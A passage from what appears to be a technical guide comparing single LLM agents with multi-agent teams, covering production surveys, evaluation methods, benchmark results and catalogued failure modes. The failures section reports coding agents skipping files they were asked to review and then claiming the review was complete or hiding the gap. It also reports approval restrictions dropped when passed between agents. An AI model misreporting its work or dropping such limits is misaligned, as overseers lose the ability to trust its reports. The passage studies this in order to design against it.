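Companies mostly keep their agents' runs short. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people building agents. Among the 86 respondents with a system in live or pilot use, 68 percent of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than 5. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used a predefined sequence of steps. One team's system for getting insurance approval always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model decides only how to carry out each step. By the definitions used here, many of these "agents" are workflows with a small agent inside some of the steps. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated copy of its systems with strict checks on the results.

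People also do most of the checking. Among those who answered the question about evaluation, 74 percent relied on human reviewers and 52 percent used a model as a judge, often together with people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers, and instead used customer feedback, live monitoring or side-by-side trials of two versions. Only 39 percent of the surveyed systems had been compared with existing software or human work. Most teams therefore lacked the measured evidence that the rule about adding stages requires, namely that the agent was better than something simpler.

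The interviews suggest why. In regulated fields, teams had to pay experts to write test cases, sometimes for months. Teams may not learn the true result of an insurance decision until long afterward, and each client may want different tools and dialogue. Code is easier to check because it either passes its tests or fails them.

The survey's respondents were volunteers, many of them probably from the researchers' own networks. It closed in October 2025, and stronger models may have lengthened the runs since then. It also covers only systems that reached a pilot, so it cannot show that short runs cause success. Still, the practice fits the results on repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably can be useful if a person approves each action, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, but may be unacceptable if nobody does.

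### Testing a whole run

Tests of an agent should grade the result and leave the route open. One run may look up the order before asking for the customer's reason, and another may ask first, and both can end in a correct refund. Li and colleagues removed any task whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. They give each remaining task $m$ checks, where check $c_i$ equals 1 if the run passes it and 0 if it fails, and grade the run by multiplying them:

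$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i.$$

If any check fails, the product is zero. For a refund, the checks could be that the right item was refunded, the amount is correct, no other record changed, and the reply matches the records. The database comparison from the tool stage covers the first three. It needs to run after the conversation ends, because an agent may correct an early mistake or undo an early success.

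The team should then run every case several times, resetting the data before each run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. If the agent never solves a case, it may lack a tool or a document, or the expected answer may be wrong. If it solves a case only sometimes, the team can compare a successful run with a failed one and look for the step where they diverge. The team should also reword the request in some of the repeats, because Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are sensitive to paraphrase. For example, "End my plan" and "cancel my subscription" should lead to the same change in the records.

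Testing whether an agent stops when it should requires separate cases, including requests it should refuse, requests that need a person, and jobs that are already complete. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) groups tasks by whether an agent should go ahead, divert or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash got 54 percent of the "go" tasks right at least once in three attempts, but none of the 18 "divert" tasks. A test with only jobs the agent should finish would have missed this weakness.

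The round limit needs testing too. Tasks in the simulated bank require between 1 and 33 tool calls, so a limit of 10 would make some of them impossible. The lengths of successful runs are a better guide to the limit than an arbitrary number. The team should also lower the limit to interrupt some runs and check what they leave behind. An agent handling an exchange might cancel the old order and reach the limit before it creates the new one, leaving the customer with neither.

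Asking the agent how confident it is will catch only some of the runs that should go to a person. On the cleaned airline tasks, when one successful run and one failed run were compared at random, GPT-5.5 was more confident in the successful one about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Finally, someone has to read full transcripts, including some from runs that passed. A database check cannot show whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before paying, since the records may look the same either way. It also cannot distinguish a sound decision from a lucky one. Reading transcripts also exposes bad tests. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. In December 2025 the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed all results for one agent design because its worked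 examples contained questions from the test.

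## Does adding more agents raise success?

Adding agents raises success most clearly on research that splits into separate searches, and lowers it most clearly on jobs in which each step depends on the one before. Comparisons with a single agent are easy to get wrong because several agents usually do more work than one. A team that reads four times as much text may score higher for that reason alone.

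A team of agents may outperform a single agent only because it uses more computation. Researchers try to control for this by giving both the same amount, usually counted in tokens. If the team still does better, the division of labor probably explains why. If its lead disappears, a single agent with a higher limit might do as well, with fewer parts to build and test.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

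*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. Every design had the same tools and task prompts. The table gives the average number of turns per task, where a turn is one exchange in which a model reasons and responds. Overhead is the extra turns as a share of the single agent's 7.2.

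| Design | How the agents work | Turns | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | None |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 285% |
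| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which also exchange some messages directly | 44.3 | 515% |

The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | About 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | About 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | About 56% (independent) |
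| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The paper reports relative changes, so the rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent in financial analysis appears as +80.8 percent, and the fall from 56.8 to 17.0 percent in planning as −70.0 percent. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3 percent. Without the finance tasks, where the gains were large, the average would be about −15 percent, and without planning as well, it would be about −6 percent.

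Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to explain the two extremes. In PlanCraft, an agent has to make objects in the game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup was instant, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

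The finance questions take a human expert 15 to 30 minutes each. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, then followed one lead after another, but its research was too narrow. In a centralized team, one agent researched the news and regulators, another the filings and a third the effects on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

An ordinary refund is more like the stone wall, because the assistant needs the order before it can check the date, and the date before it can pay. Finding out why returns of one boot had doubled would be more like the finance task, because one agent could read customers' complaints while another compared deliveries from different suppliers.

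The two kinds of task are similarly difficult. On the paper's 0-to-1 complexity scale, finance scores 0.407 and planning 0.419. Even if the scores differed more, the scale would be a poor predictor of whether adding agents helps, because one of its three components is how much performance fell when several agents did the task.

The independent design is deliberately weak, with no voting or comparison of answers, so its poor results are not evidence against running an agent several times and choosing the best answer. Kim and colleagues also used the same prompts for every model and did not tune them for each design, which may have hurt the results of the teams that depend most on good instructions.

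The budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues report matching the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per task, but they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralized teams. Since the two designs had almost the same overall success rate, the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that count. According to the paper's description of the software, a single agent could also take only 10 steps, while a centralized team could take up to 45 (three agents, three steps each, five rounds).

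If the teams did use more compute, the average result is even less favorable to them than it looks. The finance result is also harder to interpret, because a single agent with 45 steps might have found much of what the team found.

### The 17-fold error figure

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Neither figure can be a multiple of the single-agent failure rate. Single agents failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, so a team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times their failure rate.

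The figure measures how much extra work came from failures of coordination, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in records of the agents' runs. They also define a task-level ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the paper's overall success rates, this ratio is 1.18 for independent agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three designs.

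The trace-level figure does not explain much about success. The paper's regression predicts success from properties of the task and the system. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own ($p = 0.66$), but its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant ($p = 0.022$), so it may matter more on some tasks than others. However, the regression uses one amplification figure per design for all six benchmarks. With only five designs, it can hardly distinguish the effect of amplification from the effects of overhead or anything else that differs between the designs.

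A team of agents can pass on and multiply mistakes, as the earlier bound for $n$ workers allows, but 17.2 is a bad estimate of how many more tasks will fail.

### The 45 percent threshold

The paper also suggests that developers stop adding agents once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks, because beyond that point additional agents tend to make results worse. The general idea is plausible, since a good agent leaves less to improve and the coordination overhead remains, but the evidence for a threshold at 45 percent is much weaker.

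The threshold comes from two coefficients in the regression. One, 0.040, is the effect of adding agents when the single agent's success rate is average. The other, −0.236, is how much that effect changes as the single agent's success rate rises by one standard deviation. Adding agents stops helping where the two cancel:

$$\frac{0.040}{0.236} = 0.170$$

standard deviations above the average. Kim and colleagues convert this to about 45 percent. The conversion is puzzling, because single agents averaged 46.6 percent and the threshold should be higher than the average.

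The larger problem is that the coefficient in the numerator is uncertain. It is not significantly different from zero ($p = 0.49$), and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. With that interval, even if the denominator were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. If a standard deviation were 20 points, the threshold could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 60 percent.

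The denominator is also less certain than it first appears. Its $p$-value is 0.004 in the basic analysis, but 0.105 after Kim and colleagues account for dependence between results from the same benchmark, and 0.084 after they correct for testing many coefficients. In their conclusion, they call this saturation effect their most robust finding and cite $p$-values of 0.004 and 0.018, but those values belong to a different coefficient, which shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well.

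Some benchmarks don't follow the rule. On WorkBench, debate raised success even though single agents scored 62.9 percent, well above the threshold. Single agents scored below the threshold on Terminal-Bench, at 34.4 percent, but three of the four team designs did worse and the fourth gained less than a percentage point.

Kim and colleagues report that the rule was right in 15 of 16 cases (94 percent) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each case is one model on one benchmark. Comparing each single agent with the best of its four teams in their published scores gives the same result, but comparing it with the four teams' average gives 13 of 16. Taking the best of four noisy scores favors the teams, so the rule can easily be right about weak single agents.

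Chance also makes results for strong single agents more likely to fit the rule. Each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 points either way. An agent with a true success rate of 45 percent will score 60 percent or more in about one test in eight. When that happens, teams of equal ability will usually score lower, which makes it look as though the agent was too good to need help.

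### Predicting the best design

Kim and colleagues say their regression picked the best design for 87 percent of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20 percent for random choice. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data, so the regression is useful if a team's task closely resembles one of them.

The regression did badly on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using the web research benchmark. It predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, but it wasn't the best for any of them. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid design scored 39 percent, compared with 45 percent for a single agent.

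The model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents account for most of the regression's predictive power. With only these, it explained 36.0 percent of the variation in held-out results. Adding all the measures of coordination raised that to 37.3 percent. A developer could test the designs directly and lose little by ignoring overhead, redundancy and error amplification.

Kim and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that tasks with many tools suffer most from the inefficiency of using several agents. They rely on a negative coefficient for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools. But single agents score highest on this measure of efficiency, so a negative coefficient implies that their advantage shrinks as tools are added. This reading fits the results better, since teams did nearly as well as the single agent on WorkBench, which has 16 tools,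 and mostly did worse on Terminal-Bench, which has two. However, the coefficient loses statistical significance when the analysis allows for results clustering by benchmark, so neither reading is secure.

### Why messages can lose information

A theoretical argument also favors using one agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) start from the fact that agents in a team usually work from messages and summaries, while a single agent has everything in one context.

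Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context, and $M$ a message that an agent writes from $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A standard result called the data-processing inequality says that

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

A message $M$ made from the context $C$ cannot contain more information about the answer than $C$ does. The lowest error rate achievable from $M$ is also never below the lowest achievable from $C$, because anyone who has $C$ could write $M$ and then do what its recipient would do.

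For example, one agent might summarize a customer's order history for another. If the summary leaves out a second pair of boots, the agent that receives it cannot work out which pair the customer means, though it could have if it had read the history itself.

The mathematics is right, but it depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, although models miss things in long prompts. The second is that the message comes only from $C$. An agent that searches the web or opens a database brings in information that was not in the original context, so the inequality does not apply to a comparison with an agent that did not retrieve that information. Anthropic's and Kim's research agents all gather new information this way.

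The inequality also has no term for computation. A list of 500 payments contains everything needed to find the total, but a model can still add it up wrongly. Splitting the list between agents might give a better answer without adding any information. The argument therefore explains how a team can do worse than a single agent, but it does not prove that a team will do worse in practice when both use the same number of tokens.

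### Results by token budget

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The models had no tools. A single agent and a team got the same total budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, and the team had to divide it among its members. The table averages results for Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, agents work through them in order, and a final agent combines the results.

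| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Best of five team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% (parallel roles) |

Single agents had the highest average accuracy at every budget except the lowest. Their lead over the best team was 3 points at 1,000 tokens and almost nothing at 10,000, although at the larger budget the single agent used far fewer of the tokens it was allowed.

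At 100 tokens, the lowest budget, single agents did clearly worse than teams. Tran and Kiela attribute this to the budget being too small for useful reasoning, but that doesn't explain why teams did so much better. The gap between debate and the single agent was about 2 points for the two open models and about 14 points for the two Gemini models. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's interface did not control thinking reliably, and that teams produced more visible thinking than a single agent under the same requested limit. The budget also excluded final answers. Each member of a team writes an answer for the next one to read, so a team can do some of its reasoning there without using its budget. The result is therefore probably due more to how tokens were counted than to any advantage of teams.

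The paper's title is too broad even for the larger budgets. On MuSiQue, debate beat the ordinary single agent for Gemini 2.5 Pro at every budget from 500 tokens up. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent and the single agent 41.9 percent. With the DeepSeek model, the single agent scored 40.7 percent at 1,000 tokens and the best team 33.4 percent. Whether a team does better than a single agent may depend on the model as well as the task.

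Single agents and teams also got different questions right. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, 124 of 1,175 questions were answered correctly by only the single agent, and 72 by only the sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. This helped when the single agent had stopped looking too soon, but it also led the team off the subject. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

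The theory predicts that teams will do relatively better when a single agent cannot use its context well. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70 percent. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol had a similar but weaker effect. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed slightly ahead even at the highest level.

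Few real prompts have 70 percent of their words replaced at random. The irrelevant sentences are much closer to what a search returns, and the single agent kept its lead when those were added. This is some evidence against using several agents just because the context contains distracting material. It is weak evidence about very long contexts, because Tran and Kiela added only a limited number of sentences and tested one small model.

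### Sending only the difficult cases to a team

A task can vary so much between users that neither a single model call nor a multi-agent pipeline suits all of them. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) compared a single model call with several multi-agent pipelines for recommending products. Each system received a customer's past Amazon purchases and a list of candidate products, and ranked the candidates to predict which one the customer would choose next.

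On representative samples of customers, the single call was Pareto-efficient, meaning that no alternative was better on one measure without being worse on another. Several agents helped mainly with customers who had highly varied histories. Both splitting the job into parts and combining several rankings helped with these customers. This makes sense because it is harder to predict what someone will want next if they have bought boots, toys and garden tools than if they have bought only hiking boots.

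Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo suggest sending a request to several agents only when the likely improvement justifies the cost and delay. Delay matters because a live recommendation system often has only tens of milliseconds to respond. Their experiment is a pilot and covers only one kind of recommendation, but the principle would suit the shop's assistant if it can identify a difficult case before doing the work. Counting the different product types in a customer's history is easy, but predicting from a customer's first message that a refund will be complicated is much harder.

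### Anthropic's research system

The strongest result in favor of using several agents comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts other agents to pursue different parts of it, and reads their results. The lead agent can then start more agents or finish, and a separate agent adds the citations. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test.

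One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. The team divided up the companies and found the answers. The searches didn't depend on each other, so the task was close to ideal for several agents.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because Anthropic does not give the scores. An improvement of about 90 percent could be a rise from 20 to 38 percent or from 50 to 95 percent. If the maximum score is 100 percent, the single agent must have scored below 53 percent.

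The token budgets were not matched. Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

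The team's advantage may still be real, because a single agent's context may fill up before it can make good use of four times as many tokens. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan outside the context, since the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Having a separate context for each agent is a real benefit of the design. But a single agent can also save notes and start again with a shorter context, and Anthropic does not report how well that would have worked with the same number of tokens.

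Speed is another possible reason to use a team. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions by running three to five agents in parallel and letting each use several tools at once. A single agent can also run several searches at once, so some of this saving doesn't require a team.

Anthropic limits the claim to suitable work. It says in the post that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel, and that tasks where all agents need the same context are a poor fit.

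### A coding team found by automatic search

Coding has nevertheless produced one of the better results for multiple agents at a similar budget. In *BOAD*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued that people are bad at guessing how to divide a programming job between models, so they had software search for a good division. An orchestrator could call sub-agents like tools. Each sub-agent received only the information the orchestrator passed to it and returned a result.

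The search treats each possible sub-agent as a slot machine with an unknown payout. After a trial, another model judges whether each sub-agent helped, even if the team failed to fix the problem. In round $t$, a sub-agent that the system has tried $n$ times, with an average helpfulness of $\hat{\mu}$, gets the score

$$\hat{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}.$$

The system tries the sub-agents with the highest scores. The second term of the score is large for sub-agents with few trials, so the search does not settle too early on one that was lucky at the start. Xu and colleagues ran 20 rounds with 12 software problems, which took about 12 hours, and then tested a team with the two most helpful sub-agents. Every system in the table used the same 36-billion-parameter model. SWE-bench Live contains more recent problems than SWE-bench Verified.

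| System | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.8% | 12.3% |
| Team designed by people | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Team found by the search | 53.2% | 20.0% |

The team of agents that the search found used about as many tokens as the single agent on the older problems and 24 percent fewer on the newer ones, so its advantage cannot have come from extra computation during the test. Its longest inputs were also shorter, because the agent that edited a file did not need the whole history of finding it. When Xu and colleagues read the runs, they found that the team made smaller changes and was less likely to miss a place that needed fixing.

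Better prompts account for part of the gain. When Xu and colleagues used a model to improve the single agent's prompt over 10 rounds, without adding sub-agents, its score on the newer problems rose from 12.3 to 16.3 percent. The agent team still solved 11 more problems out of 300, but that difference could be luck.

The choice of two sub-agents is open to the same doubt. The search tested sub-agents in groups of three, but a final team of three scored 16.3 percent on the newer problems, no better than the single agent with the improved prompt. Teams of one, four and five scored 16.3, 16.7 and 13.7 percent, so only the team of two scored clearly higher. Xu and colleagues don't report using separate problems to choose the team of two before they saw these scores, and the best of five results tends to be partly due to luck.

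Even so, a developer who tries one obvious division of the work and finds no improvement has learned little about what a carefully tuned team could do. The hand-designed team did worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, as all four of Kim's teams did on average. Xu's orchestrator also did better with a prompt written for its particular sub-agents (20.0 percent) than with a general one (16.7 percent).

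### How many agents, and which models

In both studies that varied the number of agents, adding more eventually lowered success. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents on two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while a debating team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. The Flash result contradicts their warning, elsewhere in the paper, of a hard limit at three or four agents. They derived that limit by extrapolating a curve fitted to five average turn counts.

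Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams. On web research, GPT-5 workers under a GPT-5 nano orchestrator succeeded 21 percent of the time, and the reverse arrangement succeeded 19 percent of the time. The corresponding figures were 42 and 37 percent for Claude models and 23 and 18 percent for Gemini models. Each gap is small enough to be chance, but all three favor using the stronger model for the workers. Anthropic's research system instead uses its stronger model as the orchestrator. On average, Kim's mixed centralized teams scored 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model, so using a weaker orchestrator to save money may lower the success rate.

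Newer models could raise or lower the benefit of adding agents. A stronger single agent leaves less room for improvement, but a stronger orchestrator should also divide the work better. With the newest models Kim and colleagues tested, the best team beat a single agent on web research by 3 points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 points for both Gemini 3 models. Tran and Kiela compared several versions of Gemini without a token limit and found that the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. But they used the sequential team, the weakest of their five designs at high budgets. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests, so a company choosing a design now has to run its own comparison.

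### Comparing at the same cost

Suppose a single agent answers 60 percent of a company's research questions correctly at 2 cents per question, and a team of agents answers 75 percent correctly at 8 cents. To find out whether the team's design helps, the company has to test a single agent that also spends 8 cents per question.

The company could spend the extra 6 cents on a higher step limit, a stronger model, or running the agent four times and choosing the best answer. The last method is pass@k again. It would succeed 97 percent of the time if the runs were independent and a test always recognized a right answer, but only 60 percent if the agent failed on the same questions every time.

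Money is usually a better budget for this purpose than tokens. A count of thinking tokens leaves out the messages between agents, and a count of turns gives a short reply the same weight as a long one. Even a total token count is misleading when the team uses two models with different prices. The company should record waiting time separately, since a team can cost more and still finish sooner.

Tran and Kiela limited the number of tokens but did not require the models to use them all, so a single agent that stopped early was compared with teams that reasoned for longer. This makes the single agent's good results more impressive, but it leaves open whether more reasoning would have helped. When they prompted the single agent to analyze the question first, its accuracy on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 5,000-token limit rose from 41.9 to 45.5 percent, which closed most of the gap with debate.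 A fair comparison would give the single agent this kind of help before adding a second agent.

The test should cover more than one token budget within the range the company would pay for, because the ranking of the systems can change with the budget. If the company had compared Tran and Kiela's systems only at 100 tokens, it would have chosen a team of agents, but at 1,000 tokens it would have chosen a single agent.

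A team that does worse than a single agent on the same budget may still be better than the agent the company has now. In the example, the team costs 6 cents more per question and gets 15 more questions right in every 100, or 40 cents for each extra right answer. That is well worth paying if each failure would otherwise take $5 worth of a person's time. But if a single agent also reaches 75 percent when allowed to spend 8 cents per question, the company can get the same improvement for the same money without a team.

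## How systems of several agents fail

A team of agents depends on messages between its members, which a single agent doesn't have to write. Suppose the shop's manager asks a team the earlier question of why returns of one boot have doubled. The orchestrator sends one worker to the complaints and another to the suppliers' deliveries, then combines their reports. Neither worker sees everything, so a fact that one agent finds may never reach the agent that needs it.

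### From the request to the combined answer

The orchestrator can make the first mistake when it divides the work. If the shop changed the boot's size chart last month, the team may miss the change because the orchestrator assigned neither worker to check for it.

The orchestrator may also pick the wrong worker. In *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of delegation in long tasks, orchestrators chose the worker ranked best for the skill in only 14.2 percent of delegations. The rate rose to 29.5 percent when they could look up the workers' skills with a tool. When the same information was in the prompt from the start, the rate was between 7.5 and 20.8 percent, depending on the version. The second-best worker may do nearly as well, so these rates don't show how many tasks failed.

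The orchestrator then writes instructions, and it may leave out information it has. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI software, describes a program that Claude Opus 4.8 built to review contracts. The orchestrator's own prompt specified that uploaded files would arrive in a field called "file_data", but the orchestrator left that name out of its instructions to the coding agent, despite general guidance to include relevant context. Each call started a new conversation, so the coding agent saw only those instructions and any saved files. It wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64", so the finished program never read a contract.

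The orchestrator can also add details that nobody gave it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems, found that models put unsupported information into the queries they delegate, although single agents make this mistake too. In the shop, the orchestrator might ask why the new supplier's boots leak before anyone has established that leaks are the problem. The worker would then look for complaints about leaks and probably find some.

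Some instructions must reach agents unchanged, such as a rule that no agent may contact a supplier without approval. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether fixed restrictions survive being passed from one agent to the next. They survived in all 120 trials when the next agent received them directly. They survived in only 65.8 percent of trials both when the message put a plan or deadline first and when it left an unresolved approval for a later agent to handle. Ordinary code can copy such rules to every worker, so they don't depend on the orchestrator's wording.

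Workers usually return summaries, which can hide what went wrong. *Lost in Delegation* describes an orchestrator that told its worker to look up GDP growth on the World Bank's website. If a worker can't open a site like that and doesn't report the failure, the orchestrator has no reason to suggest another source. Workers may also claim to have done more than they did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. An orchestrator that read only their reports would have missed the gap in more than half of all runs.

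A summary can also present a guess as a fact. The deliveries worker may only suspect the new supplier's glue, while the orchestrator receives "glue failure" as a finding. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) is named after this loss of doubt. Attaching a confidence score helps only partly because, as *LProp* (2026) points out, the next agent still doesn't know what the alternatives were. A worker should also return the other explanations it considered.

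The hardest facts to preserve are those whose importance the worker can't see. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked in a chain to learn the rules of artificial worlds, each leaving notes for the next. The notes lost nothing when one agent could learn the rules in its own turn, but every model lost knowledge when learning them took several turns. The paper's explanation is that agents write down conclusions and omit observations they can't yet interpret. Longer notes helped, but rewording the request for notes did not. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, and the same agents did far better when they could read the original record.

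An agent that reviews complaints might notice that most of the returned boots came from one warehouse, but leave this out of its report because it explains nothing by itself. Another agent may then miss how much it would explain when combined with the delivery records. Developers can reduce this loss of information by saving each agent's full record where the other agents can search it.

Finally, the orchestrator may combine the results badly. In *Lost in Delegation*, a worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator put the year at 2022 and wrote, "Subagent is wrong." Other systems accept results without enough checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that settled on a confident probability although no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence was substantial.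 In another case, agents criticized one another's answers until a correct minority answer disappeared.

Voting can also lose information. Suppose nine agents, in three groups of three, vote on whether the supplier is to blame. Two groups vote yes, 2 to 1, and the third votes no, 3 to 0. If each group passes on only its verdict, yes wins 2 to 1, although five of the nine agents voted no. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) shows that passing on the vote counts preserves the true majority.

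### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the best-known catalogue of these problems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected records of about 200 tasks from seven open-source systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines per record. Expert annotators read more than 150 records from five of the systems, named the problems they found and grouped similar ones, rather than working from a preset list of failures.

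Three annotators then labeled the same records separately to test whether the definitions were clear. At first the definitions were unclear, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.24. The researchers rewrote, merged and split the definitions until kappa reached 0.88. Using the final list, OpenAI's o1 model agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.77. The table shows each type's share of all recorded failures, using figures from the paper's April 2025 version.

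| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (41.8%) | Repeats a step | 17.1% |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.0% |
| | Doesn't know when to stop | 9.8% |
| | Loses conversation history | 3.3% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 0.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (36.9%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 14.0% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 11.7% |
| | Drifts off the task | 7.2% |
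| | Restarts the conversation | 2.3% |
| | Withholds information | 1.7% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 0.2% |
| Verification (21.3%) | Stops too early | 7.8% |
| | Checks nothing, or not enough | 6.8% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 6.7% |

The name of the second group suggests poor communication, but its most common type, acting against one's own reasoning, needs only one agent. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which need two, make up less than 2 percent of the total. Single agents repeat steps and stop too early as well. The taxonomy is therefore a useful list of things to look for, but it doesn't show how many of these failures come from using several agents. (Three of the types, repeated steps, lost history and restarts, assume a shared process and don't carry over to agents with separate owners, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026).)

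The shares may also understate how often agents fail to pass information to each other. In the contract program, the visible fault is code that reads the wrong field. To recognize it as withheld information, an annotator would have to find the correct field name in the orchestrator's prompt and then confirm that no message contained it.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems, ChatDev and AG2, and both improved. ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company, completed 25.0 percent of a set of programming tasks before the changes, 34.4 percent with better role instructions and 40.6 percent with a changed structure. Those percentages would fit 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the larger gain may be only five tasks.

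They conclude that simple fixes are not enough, which seems fair, since ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. They also conjecture that better models won't remove all these failures, because even skilled people fail in badly designed organizations. The ChatDev repairs don't test this, because they changed the prompts and the structure without changing the model. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the shares may be quite different today.

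### One error, shared or local

Records of failed runs show which problems occur together with failure, but not how much damage each one does. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured the damage by planting errors. They used three Qwen models in six team designs to answer questions that need facts from several documents. Each team answered every question twice, once normally and once after another model had changed a detail such as a name, date or quantity. The error went either to every agent that read the shared input or to only one agent.

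The shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over the six designs. The error at a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents received one. The loss also depended on the design. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent for a team connected in a mesh, but only from 34 to 28 percent for a team that worked in rounds of feedback.

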